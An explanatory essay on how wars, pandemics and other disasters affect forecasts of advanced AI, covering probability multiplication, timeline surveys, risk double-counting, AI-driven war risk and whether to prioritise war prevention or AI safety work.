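Kokotajlo's 2020 list came with a way to put disasters back into forecasts. Its entries include a major nuclear exchange, a solar storm that knocks out the world's electrical grid, and the loss of a technology hub to an earthquake or terrorist attack. Readers estimate the probability that each entry will happen, in a way that matters strategically, before advanced AI arrives. They can then click a button to generate a random future in which some entries happen and others don't.

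This guards against the habit of ignoring events because each one is unlikely. If 20 independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, two happen on average, and the chance that none happens is only 12%. Kokotajlo also used the button to check his own guesses. The futures it produced seemed too crazy, so he decided his probabilities were probably too high.

The button's main weakness is that it treats every entry as independent, although a war makes a depression more likely. Kokotajlo suggested entering probabilities for the next five years only, generating a future, revising the probabilities in light of it, and repeating this until advanced AI arrives. A war in the first five years can then raise the chance of a depression in the next five. This takes more work, and the results are only as accurate as the guessed probabilities, but it is a sensible way to handle events that affect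 each other.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less by 2043. It lists ten conditions for this and estimates the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier ones have been met.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
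| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks quickly enough | 40% |
| Running AI becomes cheap enough | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become available | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
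| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all ten conditions gives 0.4%. The combined chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemic and depression is 60% (70% × 90% × 95%). These three risks lower the estimate substantially, but without them it would still be only about 0.7%.

One critic objected that the method treats alternative routes to the same goal as steps that must all succeed. If algorithms turn out much better than expected, for example, AI needs less computing power. The critic compared the estimate to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the true answer is 1 in 2. The authors replied that their probabilities were conditional, so they had allowed for success at one step making the next easier. That makes the multiplication valid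 if every step is necessary, but not if a big success at one step could make up for failure at another.

Another reader pointed out that the list included only events that could knock AI off course, and suggested three that could put it back on: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each has a 5% chance, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. One author called this addition very reasonable and accepted that it led to much higher numbers.

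In a discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one participant guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making AGI by 2043 more likely. The participant thought the chance was higher if the war began by about 2030, and close to zero if it began in 2041.

The paper's 70% figure for war also depends on its 2043 deadline. The paper estimates that losing TSMC would delay AGI by a few years, which would derail the forecast only if AGI were otherwise due shortly before 2043. A delay from 2030 to 2033 would not count. The 70% is therefore the chance that war does not delay AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace, and it does not apply to other deadlines.

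The forecast looks much too low after the progress of 2025 and 2026, though nobody can score it until 2043. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In April 2026, the best AI models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

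These experts do not expect especially rapid progress. Their median date for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work is 2050, if it happens this century. They give it an 80% chance of happening this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2039, which implies a roughly 20% chance by 2039. That is about 50 times the 0.4% estimate for 2043. The definitions differ because the experts did not have to consider physical work, but removing the condition about robots raises the older estimate only to about 0.7%.

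The forecast could still prove right about robots, or about the cost of doing every kind of work. That would do little to reassure anyone worried about AI risk, because an AI that surpassed human experts at research could be dangerous long before it could do physical work such as teaching children to swim. The forecast seems to have failed because of its technical estimates, and it was right to include disasters.

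### Why the date matters so much

If a major war has a 3% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is 0.97ⁿ. The chance of at least one war is therefore 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 11% over four years and 46% over 20.

The table applies the same 3% to some current forecasts, counting from the end of 2026. The forecasts define advanced AI differently, so the comparison is only rough.

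| Date of advanced AI | Who gives this date | Chance of a major war first |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The AI Futures Project's scenario, without a deliberate delay | 11% |
| 2039 | A quarter of the way through the expert panel's forecast | 33% |
| 2047 | The median superforecaster | 47% |
| 2050 | The median expert | 52% |
| 2065 | Three-quarters of the way through the expert panel's forecast | 70% |

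These dates can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. If the chance of war is 3% a year, that change alone would have reduced the chance of a war before that date from 69% to 52%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters. Only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 did.

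Someone who cannot choose between these forecasts can average over them. With a 50% chance that advanced AI is four years away and a 50% chance that it is 20 years away, the chance of a war first is about 29%. About four-fifths of that comes from the 20-year case, so if a war does come first, AI will probably have taken longer than many people now expect. Efforts to prevent war would therefore matter most for AI if it arrives slowly, which would also give those efforts more time to work.

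Kokotajlo noticed that slow progress has a similar effect. If scientific research stagnates, new technologies become less likely to appear before advanced AI, but wars and natural disasters become more likely to happen first because there is more time for them. Deliberately delaying advanced AI from 2030 to 2040 would also raise the chance that a war comes first, from 11% to 35%, unless governments used the time to make war less likely.

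### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose one researcher estimates that AI creates 10 percentage points of existential risk, including one point from futures in which a war leads a government to build advanced AI carelessly. A second researcher estimates that war creates 2 points, including that same point. Adding the two estimates gives 12 points, but the total should be 11 because the shared point was counted twice.

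Both estimates can still be correct if each measures how much risk would disappear without that cause. Preventing all wars would remove 2 points of risk, and making AI completely safe would remove 10, even though the total is only 11. Similarly, smoking and asbestos can together cause a cancer that neither would have caused alone. Removing either would have prevented it, so doctors can reasonably count the case under both causes, but adding the two counts would overstate the number of patients.

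The extra risk from war needs to be added to an estimate of AI risk if the forecaster assumed there would be no war, but an estimate that tried to cover every way the future could go already includes that risk. For many published estimates, the forecaster does not say which approach they took.

Forecast dates can lead to a less obvious version of the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute apparently did not ask its panel to set disasters aside, so some experts may have chosen later dates because they expected a war to slow AI down. Using those dates to calculate the chance that a war comes before advanced AI would count the war twice, because the expected delay would add years in which the war could happen. The calculation should use the date when advanced AI would arrive without the war. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer to that, although they also leave out deliberate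 slowdowns.

### When AI progress causes the war

A constant 3% a year also assumes that progress in AI has no effect on the chance of war. But Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, expects the risk of nuclear war to rise during an AI takeoff, the period when AI automates scientific research and technology changes much faster than before.

He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off. One reason is that they cannot make believable promises to each other. If one country is about to gain an overwhelming technological lead, its rival might accept a share of the benefits in return for peace, but it has no way to enforce the deal once the lead is secure. Attacking early may then seem safer. Another reason is that governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do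 and have an incentive to mislead those rivals, and fast progress gives governments more to hide.

Leaders can also start wars irrationally or for personal gain. Cotton-Barratt thinks leaders would be more likely to make serious mistakes if the military situation changed every few months and they had no similar experience to learn from. A dictator who expected AI to replace human supporters might worry less about a war being unpopular.

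AI could reduce some of these dangers, for example by helping to verify that countries are complying with an agreement, without revealing their other secrets. Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to grow before governments trust such tools enough to use them. Even someone with no idea whether AI makes war more or less likely has reason to worry. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.5%, and AI is equally likely to multiply it by ten or divide it by ten. The average risk is then about 2.5%, five times the original.

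The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. It is strongest if the lagging country realises how far behind it is while it can still act, and governments have often been slow to understand new technology. The threat of nuclear retaliation would also remain a powerful reason not to attack. Cotton-Barratt himself puts little weight on any particular estimate of the risk.

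If he is right, short AI timelines are less reassuring than the earlier table suggests. Suppose the risk of a major war is 2% a year in ordinary times but 10% a year during the last year and a half before advanced AI. The chance of a major war before advanced AI would be about 19% if AI arrives in four years and 41% if it arrives in 20, compared with 11% and 46% at a constant 3% a year. War would then be about twice as likely during the longer wait, rather than four times as likely.

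It would also be even harder to separate the harm done by a war from the existing danger, because AI progress would be fastest in the futures where war was most likely.

### Whether worrying about AI is a reason to work on war or terrorism

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argued that war could lead to a careless race for AGI, but he thought that people worried about AGI could do more by promoting cooperation on it directly than by trying to prevent wars and disasters. Such work addresses the problem itself instead of one of its possible causes, and in 2013 it attracted little money because most donors considered the subject strange. He also preferred work on international cooperation in general, because he was more certain that it would help.

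A simple calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose that AI risk is 10% without a major war and 15% with one, and that the chance of a war before advanced AI is 11%. The possibility of war adds 0.55 percentage points to AI risk. A project that cut the chance of war by a hundredth, from 11% to 10.89%, would lower AI risk by 0.0055 points. A project that cut AI risk by a hundredth, whether or not war came, would lower it by about 0.11 points, nearly 20 times as much. If the chance of war were 46%, the second project would be only about five times as good. Working on AI directly therefore has a smaller advantage for people who expect advanced AI to take longer, because that leaves more time for a war to happen first.

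William MacAskill reached a similar result for much larger disasters in his model of a civilisation that may have to develop advanced AI more than once. If each attempt has a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and each success is followed by a 10% chance of a catastrophic setback, the total risk is about 11%. Cutting the risk of each attempt to 9% would lower the total by about 1.1 points, about ten times as much as the 0.11 points gained by cutting the chance of a setback to 9%. The difference arises because every attempt carries AI risk, while a setback adds risk only by leading to another attempt.

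The ratio depends on the assumptions and would be only two to one if the risk of each attempt and the chance of a setback were both 50%. It applies only to disasters that happen after advanced AI is developed and destroy most of modern technology, which very few wars and no known terrorist attack could do.

None of these comparisons includes cost. Suppose a billion dollars could cut AI risk by 0.1 points or the chance of a setback by 2 points. In MacAskill's example, the first would lower total risk by about 0.11 points and the second by about 0.21, so preventing setbacks would be the better use of the money. These costs depend heavily on how many people already work on a problem, because the first people usually take the easiest opportunities. Tomasik accepted that his conclusion might change if preventing catastrophes became neglected by comparison. Far more people work on AI now than in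 2013, so that part of his case has weakened.

Preventing terrorism looks like a poor way to reduce AI risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a shocking attack before advanced AI, and a 10% chance that such an attack would permanently change how governments handle AI. If that change raised AI risk from 10% to 11%, ending terrorism would lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. Governments already spend heavily on counterterrorism, so another million dollars would achieve very little of that reduction.

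People have much better reasons to prevent war and terrorism than their effect on AI. Tomasik cites a 2008 survey of researchers whose median estimate was a 30% chance that wars would kill more than a billion people this century. Someone who already works on nuclear diplomacy does not need a theory about AI to justify that work, and would probably be less useful as a beginner in alignment research. But someone who cares mainly about AI risk and could work in either field should usually choose AI.

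Some work would reduce the dangers of both war and AI. Cotton-Barratt suggests that governments agree early on how to share the power that AI brings, so that a country falling behind always has a better option than war. He also wants leaders to understand their strategic situation before it starts changing quickly. A reader doubted that this would achieve much, because campaigns to change people's beliefs had done little to change their behaviour during pandemics. Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing a nuclear war means persuading a few decision-makers rather than a whole population, and that they may be more open to argument. Tomasik favoured cooperation on AGI, and an agreement to share power would be one form of it, so people who disagree about whether war or AI is the greater danger could still support such an agreement.
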